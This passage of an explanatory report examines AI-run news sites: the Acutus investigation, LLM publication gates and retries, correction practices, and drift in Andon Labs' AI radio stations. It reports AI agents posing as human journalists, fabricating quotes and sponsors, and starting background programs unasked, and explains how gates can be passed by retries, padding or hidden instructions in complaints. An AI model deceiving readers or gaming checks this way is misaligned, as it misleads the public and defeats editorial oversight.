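These interviews describe intentions and worries, but they don't include error rates from before and after a newsroom introduced a control. Many newsrooms probably don't have such figures. Sharma cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which the most common measure of AI's success was time saved.

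### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen gave the article's full title in advance, framed the subject in loaded terms, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent and that Chen's employer, The Wire by Acutus, almost certainly had no human reporters. The group's publication, Model Republic, released the investigation on April 24.

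Acutus launched on December 29, 2025, and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects from Senate races to pharmacy reform. It promised "independent reporting" but named no writers, editors or owner. Pangram's detector classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated, and attributed the remaining three to humans.

Johnston inferred the site's internal workings from code it sends to every visitor's browser, and he calls his account a "best guess". The code includes a form for creating a topic, with space for background information and questions an "AI interviewer" should ask. One button generates a draft and another regenerates it. Other tools extract quotations from research notes, check grammar and run an editorial review.

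The evidence about the review is more direct, because the site's story database, including the review results, was available at a public web address. The AI reviewer scored stories out of 100 for Associated Press style, quotation accuracy, source verification and something labelled only "acutus", and gave each a fact-checking status. For most of these categories, it flagged problems and proposed corrections. The database logged when each problem was resolved, presumably by a person.

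The median time between a story's first and last resolutions was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds after the last one. The reviewer's overall status was "needs_revision" on 42 of the 94 stories (45%), and the site published all 42.

Some of the 42 stories may have been in better shape than the "needs_revision" label suggests, because the old status would have stayed in the database if the operator accepted the proposed corrections without running the review again. But 44 seconds is hardly enough time to open the sources and check a correction. Either way, the label didn't prevent publication. Acutus had written standards, including a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard", and software that scored drafts and issued warnings. A few lines of code could have blocked any story with that label, though the operator could have deleted them just as easily.

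The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* calls Acutus's pipeline "fully automated", but the buttons and timestamps suggest that a person created the topics and clicked through the warnings. If so, Acutus formally had a human editor, who usually spent about a minute on the final review.

The AI interviewer seems to have obtained at least one real quotation. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been glad to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of independent journalists. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that the campaign group received an email from Chen in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI is an interested party, but its account is consistent with Calvin's.

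Many other quotations appear to come from existing web pages. Some articles quote unnamed Republican staffers or strategists whose views match the article's argument, and Johnston suspects that somebody fed these quotes into the software. A checker that compares an article's quotations with the research notes would pass these quotes, because anything typed into the notes counts as a source.

An outlet can ask for comment and still be unfair. One Acutus article criticised John Sherman, an AI-safety advocate, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus reported that it had contacted every listed client of Sherman's unrelated video business to ask whether they knew of his remarks and meant to keep working with him. It added that a former lieutenant governor who advises his nonprofit had not replied and "did not denounce the calls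 for violence". A program that checked the email log for requests for comment would have approved this story, even though the requests put pressure on Sherman's clients.

Johnston links the site to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of them. Without disclosing any connection, the site also quoted Hynes praising a governor's housing policy, which suited one of the firm's clients. Another Novus client is Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps finance. Johnston infers from this that the fund "may be using" Acutus to promote its agenda.

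That chain of business relationships includes no record of payment, so who paid for Acutus remains unproven. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that both OpenAI and Leading the Future have distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing new since the investigation. The connection to Novus is stronger, and it shows why independence is hard to encode, because an undisclosed client doesn't appear in the draft and an operator who wants to hide one won't tell the judge.

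### Corporate Monitor's pass mark

A score can also determine what happens to a draft. *Deploying Agentic LLM Pipelines at Scale* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes Corporate Monitor, which writes news briefings for the communications staff of a large conglomerate. It took in 36,910 different articles between September 2025 and February 2026. A group of LLM judges scores each report on faithfulness to its sources, factuality, informativeness and coherence. A report passes if it scores at least 75. Otherwise, the system tries again up to three times and flags the report for human review if it still scores too low.

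Of the 2,592 outputs that went through this gate, 85.3% passed. If that is the rate after all retries, about 381 reports needed a person's attention, or roughly two a day, which one employee could handle properly. Every scheduled run also completed successfully, which shows that the software worked but not that the briefings were good.

Lim and colleagues checked the scores against 40 expert evaluations in a pilot study. The experts tended to agree with the scores, but the study also found that the judges weren't scoring relevance to the company, so a briefing could pass with accurate, readable news that was of no use to its readers. Forty evaluations are also too few to establish how often bad reports passed. Even if the experts had found no bad reports in a random sample of 40, the true rate could have been as high as 7%.

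A single pass mark is also risky if the gate averages scores across criteria. A report that scored 95 each for faithfulness, informativeness and coherence but 15 for factuality would average 75 and pass. An operator can prevent this by setting a separate minimum score for factuality.

Corporate Monitor's operator has a reason to enforce the gate that Acutus apparently lacked. The company's own staff read the briefings, so a bad one harms the company, whereas a content farm can still earn advertising money from a false story.

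### Why retries let bad drafts through

Retries look like a safety measure, but they also give a bad draft more chances to pass. Suppose that a noisy judge wrongly passes a bad draft with probability *f*, and that the system makes up to *n* independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 10%, a single check lets through one bad draft in ten. With the original attempt and three retries, the chance that a bad draft gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

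The effect on readers depends on how many drafts are bad to begin with. Suppose 20% are bad and the judge passes a good draft 95% of the time. With one attempt, the site publishes 78% of its drafts, and 2.6% of its published stories are bad. With four attempts, it publishes 87%, and 7.9% of its published stories are bad. The operator's dashboard would show a higher pass rate, even though the share of bad stories had tripled.

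This assumes the retries don't improve anything. If each rewrite has a 50% chance of fixing the fault, about 17% of the bad drafts would still get through unrepaired, instead of 34%. The attempts also won't be fully independent, because a judge that always detects a particular fault will reject the draft every time, while one that never detects it will pass the draft on the first attempt. Rewriting makes the result less predictable, because the new version may keep the false claim but phrase it in a way the judge is more likely to accept.

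A pass rate means little unless the operator also records the number of attempts. A struggling system that passes only 38% of drafts on each attempt would reach about the same 85.3% as Corporate Monitor after four independent attempts. If 85.3% passed on the first attempt instead, retries would leave only about one of the 2,592 reports for a person to review, and the system would be close to running unsupervised.

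An operator can make retries safer by telling the writing agent which claim failed and checking that the claim has changed. The operator can also require two separate judges to pass the same version. If each judge wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts, and their errors are independent, the chance of a bad draft passing at least once in four attempts falls from 34% with one judge to about 4% with two. The real improvement would be smaller, since models tend to miss the same things.

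### Gates in fixed code

A check written in ordinary code returns the same result for the same input, so running it again can't turn a failure into a pass. RunAgentRun uses a program to block unsourced claims before an article is published. Its two agents communicate only through a shared store of files that records every change, so a person can see what either agent did and undo it. If an update to the site fails, the software restores the previous version.

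These controls protect different things. Restoring an earlier version keeps the site online but does nothing about false stories, and a claim can have a source that doesn't support it. RunAgentRun's human overseer spends minutes a day on the site and approves anything an agent is unsure about, which protects readers only if the agents report when they are unsure. Five things broke on the first day, and each repair became a permanent safeguard, which is a sensible way to build up rules. But this account was written by RunAgentRun itself when the site was new, and it gives no error rate for the published articles.

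The Actual News, an open-source software project, has a much more detailed gate. It isn't designed as a fully automated publication, since journalists write the stories and human reviewers give verdicts on claims. Software makes the decision to publish. Each story comes with a list of its claims and links from each claim to the evidence. Under the default settings, a story can go out only if it meets all of these conditions:

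- It contains at least one claim.
- The evidence contradicts none of its claims.
- Primary sources, such as official records, support at least 50% of its claims.
- No more than 10% of its claims are unsupported.
- At least two independent sources support each high-impact claim.

If a story fails, the software reports which conditions it missed. The operator keeps the thresholds in a file with numbered versions, and the system records which version applied to each story. Anyone with access to the records could then see when the operator changed a threshold, which would help distinguish drift from a deliberate lowering of standards.

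The thresholds leave room for fabrication. A story with 30 claims can pass with three unsupported ones, which is enough for an invented expert's name, job and opinion. A percentage limit also rewards padding. A story with three unsupported claims out of 20 (15%) fails, but adding ten dull, well-sourced facts lowers the share to 10%, and the story passes.

The condition for high-impact claims is stricter, but the software recognises these claims partly by their wording. It looks for statistics, large amounts of money, and terms related to accusations, such as fraud, crime and abuse. It might therefore miss a report that a politician had resigned over old tweets. An ordinary earnings report is full of statistics and large sums, so a story based only on the company's official accounts would fail for lack of a second source. The story would pass once somebody added another outlet's rewrite of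 the same accounts, because the software treats sources as independent if they have different publishers or addresses.

Turning a norm into code also requires an exact definition, because a small difference can change whether a story passes. The Actual News's documentation defines the primary-source ratio as the share of *claims* that primary sources support, but its project page prints a version of the database query that divides primary *documents* by all documents. Suppose a story makes ten claims, one backed by ten official records and the other nine by a single news article each. Its ratio is 10% under the first definition, which fails the condition, and 53% (10 out of 19) under the second, which meets it.

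The same query wrongly counts a claim once for every piece of evidence attached to it. If a story has three claims with no evidence and seven with four documents each, the query finds 3 unsupported entries out of 31, or 9.7%, and accepts a story in which 30% of the claims are unsupported. An editor reading the written rule would have no reason to suspect the problem, and test stories with one document per claim wouldn't reveal it. The code that the project runs may differ from the query on the page.

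The project passes all seven of its own tests, which check whether the software applies its thresholds correctly to prepared examples. It has not shown that stories that pass the gate are more accurate than others, because it is still at the first stage of its development plan and has not yet produced a complete local news story. It also stores declarations of conflicts of interest but doesn't use them in the decision to publish, so a story could pass with an undisclosed client behind it.

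Even a perfectly written gate depends on the labels it receives. A language model extracts the claims from the article, and if it misses one, the gate never checks it. In a version without human reviewers, a model would also label which claims the evidence supports. If the operator later switched to a more lenient model, weaker stories would pass even though the thresholds had not changed.

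## Corrections, retractions and silent deletion

Even a strict gate lets some errors through. With a checker that catches 80% of false claims, the example site would still publish about six flawed articles a day out of 50. Whether readers learn that those stories were wrong depends on what the operator does about them.

### The usual remedies

When a newsroom finds an error in a story, it can correct the story, add an editor's note, retract it or remove it. The choice depends mostly on how much of the story is still reliable.

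A correction fixes a wrong fact in an otherwise sound story and tells readers what was wrong. According to the Online News Association, *The New York Times* began printing all its corrections on page A2 in 1972, and other papers followed. Online practice varies more. Embarcadero Media Foundation's *Corrections Policy* puts the note at the end of the story. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, puts major corrections at the top and explains what caused the error, how Poynter heard about it and when it made the change. Indicator keeps a public list of its corrected articles. It calls a change an "update" only if no factual claim was wrong, which stops it from passing off a correction as routine editing.

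Changing the wording of an article without adding an editor's note hides the problem from readers. When *The New York Times* replaced an AI-generated quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre with his real words, it explained in an editor's note that AI had turned a summary into a quotation and that the reporter should have checked it. Press Gazette reports that the correction came more than two weeks after publication.

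A publication retracts a story to tell readers that they can't rely on it at all. *WIRED* retracted an article by the fake freelancer "Margaux Blanchard" and replaced it with an editor's note. In a statement that Talking Biz News reprinted, the magazine admitted that the story had not gone through a proper fact-check or a final edit by a more senior editor.

Removal is the most drastic remedy, because it also erases the evidence of what the newsroom published. The best reason for it is an author the newsroom can't vouch for. *Science* removed an article after learning that its author had impersonated a real journalist, even though the editors had found no specific errors in it. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, removed an article by "Daniel Robson" when it could not resolve its doubts about the contributor's identity. Both publications told readers why they had removed the text,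 unlike in a silent deletion, where the operator removes or alters a story without telling readers.

Established newsrooms also delete errors silently. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes a *Sacramento Bee* article that an AI tool produced from the paper's reporting on sexual assault allegations against a politician. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, and the original reporters missed the mistake when they reviewed the article. Once someone noticed, the paper removed the line without a correction, so readers of the first version had no way to know that anything had changed. This apparently violated the policy of the paper's owner, McClatchy, which says an editor changed the article because it was unclear which anonymous witness had made a statement.

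### CNET's review and two cases from 2026

In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using AI to draft basic personal finance articles. Editors prepared the outlines and edited the drafts. CNET had published 77 of these articles when critics found factual errors in one of them. The editors then reviewed all 77 and corrected 41.

Rereading all the stories raised the number CNET knew to be faulty from one to 41, more than half the total. According to the editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, only a "small number" needed substantial correction, and others had problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. CNET paused the tool and made its disclosure of AI more prominent.

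Ars Technica, another technology site, retracted an article much faster. The article, published on February 13, 2026, described an AI agent that had apparently attacked a volunteer programmer, Scott Shambaugh, in a blog post. It attributed quotes to Shambaugh's own blog that weren't there. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that one of the writers, Benj Edwards, was ill and rushing, and mistook ChatGPT's paraphrase for Shambaugh's words.

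Ars Technica published the article at 2:40 p.m. and removed it at 4:22 p.m., according to the retraction notice reprinted in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). For a while, though, the article's link led only to an error page. The editor-in-chief later apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Ars Technica fired Edwards and rewrote its guidelines to ban staff from using AI to extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source.

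In May 2026 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* had a similar problem but kept the article online, cutting seven paragraphs and correcting two quotations. It also suspended the journalist, who had wanted an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier *Berlingske* article. The tool never received that article and made up the results. Repairing a story this way is reasonable only if somebody has checked everything that remains.

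### What automated outlets did when caught

Operators of automated publications have more often removed the evidence. The South Florida Standard's operators took the whole site offline, although old versions remain on the Internet Archive, according to WLRN (2026). The *Ashland Daily Tidings*, an Oregon news site, removed many of its listed contributors while Oregon Public Broadcasting was investigating the site's use of AI, according to InvestigateWest's *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*. Brown Brothers Media deleted dozens of profiles and articles.

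Nota, a company that sells AI tools to newsrooms, shut down its own network of local news sites in April 2026. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (2026) reports that Poynter had found more than 70 examples of material copied from at least 29 outlets and 53 journalists. One of those journalists said nobody from Nota had apologised or explained. Nota described the sites as an experiment that readers were not supposed to see, but Poynter found that some of the company's messaging suggested otherwise.

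After reporters discovered its invented journalists, Ventures Media, which publishes *Elle* and *Marie Claire* in Belgium, also said it had been running a test. It replaced their names with those of the magazines and added a notice that its editorial team had reviewed and edited the AI-generated articles. Yet an executive told the broadcaster VRT that the articles "have not been editorially reviewed", so the notice was also false unless someone reviewed them later.

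A reader who commented on Johnston's investigation wrote that Acutus had told "outright lies" about PauseAI and never corrected them after the reader pointed them out. This is one angry person's account, but Acutus had no named editors and its reporter was probably software, so it is hard to see who would have handled the complaint.

RuntimeWire is more open, and Merket told WIRED that he issues corrections when he gets facts wrong. He has also retracted accurate stories, although a retraction normally means a story can't be trusted. His agents had found news about startups by searching company websites, and when the companies asked him to take the stories down, he agreed as a favour. "Founder to founder, it's like, I get it," he said. Agreeing was a failure of independence that no fact-checking agent could have prevented.

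### What three corrections can tell us

By August 2026, RuntimeWire had issued three corrections, equal to about 0.2% of the 1,627 articles it published in its first 11 weeks. The true share is probably a little lower, since WIRED put the total at nearly 2,000 articles by then.

It would be easy to read this as an accuracy rate. AI News Daily's *Corrections & Updates* does something similar, noting that no other corrections "have been required in the past 30 days" and adding, "We're proud of our accuracy rate". But an error leads to a correction only if somebody notices it and the publication then acts:

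share of stories corrected = *e* × *d* × *r*

Here *e* is the share of stories with an error, *d* is the chance that the publication learns of the error, and *r* is the chance that it then publishes a correction. A low result can come from a low value of any of the three.

For newspapers, *d* × *r* is small. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the communication scholar Mike Ananny cites a study by Scott Maier, which found that 22 small and mid-sized American newspapers had corrected only 11% of 2,700 flawed stories. In another survey, 61% of 4,800 people whom newspapers had used as sources said the stories contained errors. A review of accuracy studies from 1936 to 2005 found mistakes in 41% to 61% of articles.

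If RuntimeWire also corrects 11% of its flawed stories, its three corrections imply about 27 flawed stories, or 1.7% of the total. Its error rate would then be roughly one twenty-fourth that of newspapers at the low end of that review. A gap that large is hard to believe, though some advantage is plausible, because the site often works from company announcements and official documents, and because people quoted in a newspaper may count as errors things that an editor would not. If instead 11% of RuntimeWire's stories contained an error, as on the example site, about 179 would be flawed and the site would have corrected fewer than one in fifty of them.

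Automated publications probably miss more of their errors than newspapers do. Ananny writes that when a newspaper fixes a mistake, it is often because the reporter has a personal connection to the subject or the source. Software has no such connections. If it has rewritten another outlet's article, the people quoted may not know the new version exists. The newspaper studies also found that many sources thought asking for a correction was futile, and an anonymous website gives them even less reason to try.

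Self-reporting of errors is unreliable too. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, noticed in late 2025 that two of his blog posts contained AI-generated quotations but didn't correct them at the time. A journalist later checked all 53 posts and found unverifiable quotations in 15. Until then, a reader judging the blog by its corrections would have found nothing wrong.

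A correction count therefore means little unless the publication also reports how many stories were rechecked. A sudden rise may even be a good sign. CNET's corrections jumped because its editors had finally checked the stories, and an automated publication that starts taking complaints seriously should expect a similar rise.

### How software could correct a story

Forkast, a news site whose reporters are AI "minds", has one of the more detailed written procedures for corrections. An AI editor, the "editor-mind", reviews every complaint. Forkast's *Corrections Policy* sets a target of two hours for fixing clear factual errors, six hours for errors that need more verification, and 24 hours for complex cases. These are only targets, and as the News-USA Today case shows, a site may not keep its published promises. The policy is still a useful starting point for a full process.

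If a site like Hoodline reported that a district attorney had been charged with murder, and the DA's office complained, the software would need to do seven things.

1. Receive the complaint. The site needs an address that works and a form that asks for the article's link, the disputed statement and any evidence. NeuronFeed's *Corrections Policy*, for a site that combines news with a database of company funding, asks for a primary source where possible. Forkast aims to reply within 24 hours, even if its investigation takes longer.

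2. Identify the claim. The office may write only that "your story about us is false". If the site kept the list of claims that its fact-checking agent made before publication, together with the evidence for each, the software can match the complaint to one of them. Otherwise it has to split the article into claims again and guess which evidence the first check relied on.

3. Recheck the claim with fresh evidence. The new check should start with whatever the complainant supplied and with the court record, and preferably use a different model from the one that accepted the claim. It should also exclude the site's own article and any copies of it.

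4. Change the text. The headline, summary, image caption and social media preview may all repeat the error. If one detail was wrong, the software can replace it and then compare the two versions to make sure that the model has changed nothing else. In this example there is no story left without the charge, so the site should retract it.

5. Label the change. Forkast's notes on minor corrections give the time, the old statement and the new one. For material corrections it also preserves the original text, but preserving a false murder accusation could keep spreading it. NeuronFeed handles defamatory material through takedowns instead. A retraction notice can explain that the story confused the prosecutor with the accused without reprinting the article.

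6. Find other stories that reused the claim. Searching for the same words isn't enough, because a later article might refer to "the embattled district attorney" without mentioning the charge. The software can search by meaning, using the embeddings that it already uses to group articles. It should also correct any lasting record that it writes new stories from. When NeuronFeed changes a funding figure in its database, the rankings and totals based on it update within minutes. RuntimeWire turns some of its stories into translations, podcasts and videos, and a correction would have to reach those as well.

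7. Notify everyone who received the story. Acme News' *Corrections & Retractions Policy* covers mistakes in the stories it licenses to other outlets as well as those on its own site. Science Feedback's *Corrections policy*, from a fact-checking organisation, also covers errors that it shared on social media.

Software could do the sixth step much better than most newsrooms, which have no complete record of the claims in their archives. It is less suited to judging how serious an error is. Forkast sends a case to its human managing editor, Joseph, if the story has spread widely, the error affects somebody's reputation, or the sourcing has failed badly. All the worst cases in this report meet at least one of those conditions, so Forkast's process is automatic mainly for less serious errors.

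### False complaints

A correction system can also remove true stories. People and companies have a reason to complain about accurate reporting that hurts them. Poynter's *An artist didn’t like a newspaper’s story about him* reports that the artist went further and published fake retractions in the newspaper's name. A checker that searches the web for new evidence could mistake a fake retraction for a real one.

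Persistence can work even without forged evidence. Suppose that the rechecking agent wrongly rejects 8% of true claims, as DeepFact-Eval did in its best test. If somebody complains ten times about a true claim, and each check is independent, the chance that the agent rejects it at least once is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

A complainant can resubmit a complaint until the software accepts it, much as a rejected article can be resubmitted until it passes the publication gate. The repeated checks wouldn't be independent, so the chance of eventual acceptance should be lower than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest, but the complainant can raise it by changing the wording each time. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping one file for each disputed claim and reopening it only when a complaint brings new evidence. A complaint might also contain hidden instructions for the model that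 reads it, so the software should treat the text only as a claim to investigate.

Original reporting is the most vulnerable to being wrongly withdrawn, because the rechecking agent will find no independent support for it and may find a firm denial on the website of the company involved. The agent should therefore withdraw a claim only if it finds evidence against it, not just because no other source supports it.

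Deleting a story is also usually easier for the operator than defending it, especially when the complaint mentions a lawyer. One simple safeguard is to let the software correct details by itself but require a named person to approve any removal, although the person in that role at RuntimeWire still removed accurate stories.

### Copies that no correction reaches

A false story can spread within minutes. In 2026 NPR reporter Nina Totenberg misheard an announcement and reported on air that Justice Samuel Alito had retired from the US Supreme Court, and NPR posted a prewritten article. According to PR Daily's *NPR explains how wrong reporting on Alito retirement got to air*, the article was online for only a few minutes, but outlets including Bloomberg and Vox repeated the news and had to retract it.

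Those outlets had editors who were following the story, but copies elsewhere can stay online much longer. OpenAI found that an operation based in Iran had used ChatGPT to place almost 100 articles under seven false names. The *Port St Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, took down one of them. The same article still appeared to be online at another Florida paper, the *Apalachicola Times*, when Press Gazette wrote about it in October 2026.

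Syndication, in which one outlet supplies stories to others, should make this easier because the supplier knows its customers. When a reading list with nonexistent books appeared in the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* in 2025, the supplier, King Features, could contact the "handful" of publishers that had used the list. Acutus, however, offered every article free to any publisher through a public feed, under a licence that allowed republication. It could have posted corrections in the feed, but it would not have known who had already copied a story.

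Ananny points out that companies train language models on news archives that contain decades of uncorrected errors. He thinks any single mistake is unlikely to reappear in a model's answers, because models learn from many sources. But a correction can't reach a model that has finished training, although a later search may find the corrected page. If the operator has deleted the page, the search may find only copies of it.

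### Nobody to contact

A complaints process can't begin if nobody answers, as at News-USA Today, or if every message bounces, as at We News, however good the rest of the software is.

Invented bylines also remove someone who might have spotted the problem. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter in Ohio, complained publicly that while she was on her honeymoon, Cleveland.com had published a story under her name that she had neither written nor reviewed. The site replaced her byline with that of a desk that uses AI tools to help produce its articles, and added a note admitting the error. Sofia Delgado of the South Florida Standard couldn't have complained, because she wasn't a real person.

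A named person can be useful for corrections without reading every story. Because Merket's byline is on RuntimeWire, a company harmed by a story at least knows whom to call. Whether anyone can also hold an operator legally responsible is a separate question.

### Learning from mistakes

Ananny argued in May 2024 that how the press handles errors is part of press freedom. The press has always depended on technology and on other institutions, he reasoned, so its freedom has to mean more than the absence of government censorship. It also includes the ability to notice its own mistakes, decide which ones matter and change how it works. A press with this freedom, which he calls "recursive press freedom", can understand and rebuild the systems behind its journalism without relying on outsiders.

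Ananny thinks generative AI threatens this ability because much of what causes the errors is in models and datasets that private companies control. A newsroom can see that a model has invented a quotation, but it can't inspect the training data or repair the model. He wants newsrooms to be able to reject such systems or build their own, but acknowledges that few small newsrooms can afford to.

An operator can still learn a good deal without examining the model's internals. Ars Technica didn't need to know why ChatGPT had paraphrased a blog post before banning the practice that let the paraphrase into print. An automated publication that saved every instruction, source and verdict could also rerun a failed story with a new rule in place to see whether the rule would have caught the error. An editor can't rerun a reporter's work this way. But the test works only while the same model is available,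 and the company that supplies the model can change or withdraw it, so Ananny's worry about dependence is well founded here.

He also criticizes how newsrooms have used the freedom they already have, writing that they often describe their mistakes as rare and unimportant and don't change the habits that caused them. An automated publication can do the same by treating each complaint as a request to fix one page. Forkast instead promises to look for patterns of errors in a subject area or in one author's work and to change its sourcing rules or verification steps in response. That requires a record of past mistakes. If an operator silently deletes a false resignation story, the software that chose the topic keeps running, and the operator no longer has the story to test a new rule against.

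## How output drifts over months, and why

Hardly anyone has compared a news site's early stories with its stories from months later to see whether the quality dropped. The closest thing to a direct test began in December 2025, when Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, launched four radio stations.

### Four radio stations without an editor

*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes four stations, each run by an AI agent using a different company's model. Each agent started with $20, enough for a few songs, and had to earn any more money it needed. The agents buy music, plan the schedule, talk between songs, answer listeners' calls and posts, and track their finances, and they can search the web for news. Andon Labs gave all four the same prompt, telling them to "develop your own radio personality and turn a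 profit" and that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever.

| Station | Model in May 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under an earlier model, its commentary shrank to one template full of jargon |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok 4.3 | It repeated one weather report for 84 days and invented sponsors |
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Opus 4.7 | Under the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5, it turned to activism after a single news story |
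| OpenAIR | GPT-5.5 | It stayed stable but almost ignored the news |

The Gemini station changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro began as a warm and natural host, introducing "Here Comes the Sun" by explaining that George Harrison wrote it in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting. But within 96 hours of launch it ran short of material and began recounting historical disasters, following each with an ironic song. After describing the 1970 Bhola cyclone and giving an estimated death toll of 500,000, it played "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. The model's written reasoning shows that it chose the song for the line "it's going down". A fact-checking agent would probably have passed this segment, since the details broadly match standard accounts of the storm.

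On December 17 Andon Labs switched the station to Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, and the station began using phrases such as "structural recalibration" and "sound hierarchy". It first used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" on January 6, and was repeating it 80 times a day by January 10 and 229 times a day by January 14. By February it was rotating through eight show names tied to the time of day, always with the same paragraph structure and sign-off. About 99% of its commentary followed this template for 84 days. In about 4,461 broadcasts, the station named only one real-world entity.

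Nobody decided on this change, so it counts as drift. The model switch may have started it, but the catchphrase appeared 20 days later and spread while the same model was running.

The GPT station shows that stability isn't the same as quality. Software that checked only for changes in output would have rated it the best of the four, but the station hardly mentioned the news and so had few chances to get it wrong.

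The trial had only one station per model, so nobody can tell how much of each result was due to chance. A second Gemini station might have settled on a different catchphrase or on none. Most of the run also used older models. Gemini 3 Flash ran Backlink Broadcast for 132 of the 154 days between its launch and Andon Labs' report, and newer models have since replaced all the ones in the table. The Gemini template and the Grok weather report both lasted 84 days, but that may only be because Andon Labs analysed 84 days of output.

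The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* presents the trial as showing what AI does over long periods without human guidance. That is mostly fair, although people decided when to replace the models. The period from December 10 to May 13 is also closer to five months than six.

The trial's biggest limit is that the stations were entertainment businesses with a profit goal. Their prompt had no instruction to be accurate or cover the news, and radio hosts repeat slogans on purpose. The stations also had no editorial rulebook, fact-checking agent or publication gate. The trial therefore shows that output can drift without encoded standards, but not that encoded standards fail. Corporate Monitor ran behind a gate for six months, but its overall pass rate doesn't show whether its briefings changed from month to month.

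The trial also can't separate the causes of drift, because each station was exposed to several at once. Controlled experiments can test each cause individually, but most use tasks very different from journalism.

### Copying its own past output

A language model has no memory of yesterday's broadcast, so the software around it has to keep a history of earlier output, notes and search results, and give the model some of it each time it writes. Without that history, a round-the-clock host would introduce itself to listeners every few minutes.

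The history also encourages repetition. If nine of the last ten segments ended with "Stay in the manifest", the next one probably will too, and that ending then joins the history. Suppose that a share *x* of today's segments contain the phrase, and that copying raises tomorrow's share to

*x* + *rx*(1 − *x*)

where *r* measures how strongly the model copies. While the phrase is rare, its use grows by a factor of about 1 + *r* each day. Growth slows as *x* approaches 1, because few segments are left without it. The counts from the Gemini station have roughly this shape. If it used the phrase once on January 6, use tripled each day until January 10 and then grew by 30% a day until January 14. Three counts can't confirm the formula, but they fit copying better than they fit a sudden change caused by the new model.

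Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's own mistakes make it more error-prone. In their very easy task, the model received a list of words, each with a number, and had to add a word's number to a running total whenever the researchers named that word. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, but the best model tested fell below a 50% chance within 15 turns.

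To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers so that the history contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, so length alone also lowers accuracy. Larger models were no better at ignoring their past errors, but models that reason before they answer were not affected by them.

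Reasoning may protect a news site less well than it protects arithmetic, because a model can recalculate a sum and find the error, but an overused catchphrase contains no error to find. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning models also got stuck in loops, in some cases because they avoided a correct step that was harder. Repeating an old weather report is likewise easier than looking up a new one. In the paper's own tests, agents with access to email and the chat service Discord got into circular conversations and responded to harmless requests by starting background programs with no instruction to stop.

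Copying does more damage when agents write their own rules. Many systems let an agent review its past work, note what seemed to succeed and consult the notes later. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistake in such a system can survive deletion. The agent acts on a faulty rule, the software records those actions, and the agent may write the same rule again when it next reviews the records. On a news site, an agent might note that stories about one company's products do well and write more of them. If the operator deletes the note, the extra stories remain in the archive, and the agent could easily reach the same conclusion from them.

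Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, using three models and ten rounds of learning. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and task type, a basic agent that kept no memory between tasks succeeded on about 41% of new tasks. Agents that stored only their own rules succeeded on 49.0%, and agents that stored only records of past events succeeded on 53.5%. The best design, which kept the records but wrote fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it, reached 59.9%.

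The harm from storing rules depended heavily on the model. When the researchers changed only whether the agent kept its guidance, Llama-4-Scout's success on household chores was 26.7% with stored guidance and 54.7% without. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 92.7% and 96.0%. The evidence that stored errors carry over into new rules is weaker, because it only shows associations between old and new rules. But *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found a related effect in a driving agent. When the agent saved its own imperfect drives as examples, it immediately did worse than a version whose saved examples were all correct.

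These results affect how an automated publication should maintain its rules. RunAgentRun, for example, made each of its first-day repairs a permanent safeguard. This is reasonable if a person or a test confirms that each new rule works, but riskier if the agents infer the rules from what they have already published.

### Searches that narrow, then stop

The Gemini station's broadcasts had almost no connection to the outside world, even though all four agents could search the web for fresh material. The way an agent searches may help explain this. An agent writes its own queries, usually in the vocabulary it has been using. A search for "high-velocity breakthroughs", one of the station's phrases, is likely to return business jargon rather than the day's events. The results then enter the agent's history and supply words for the next query.

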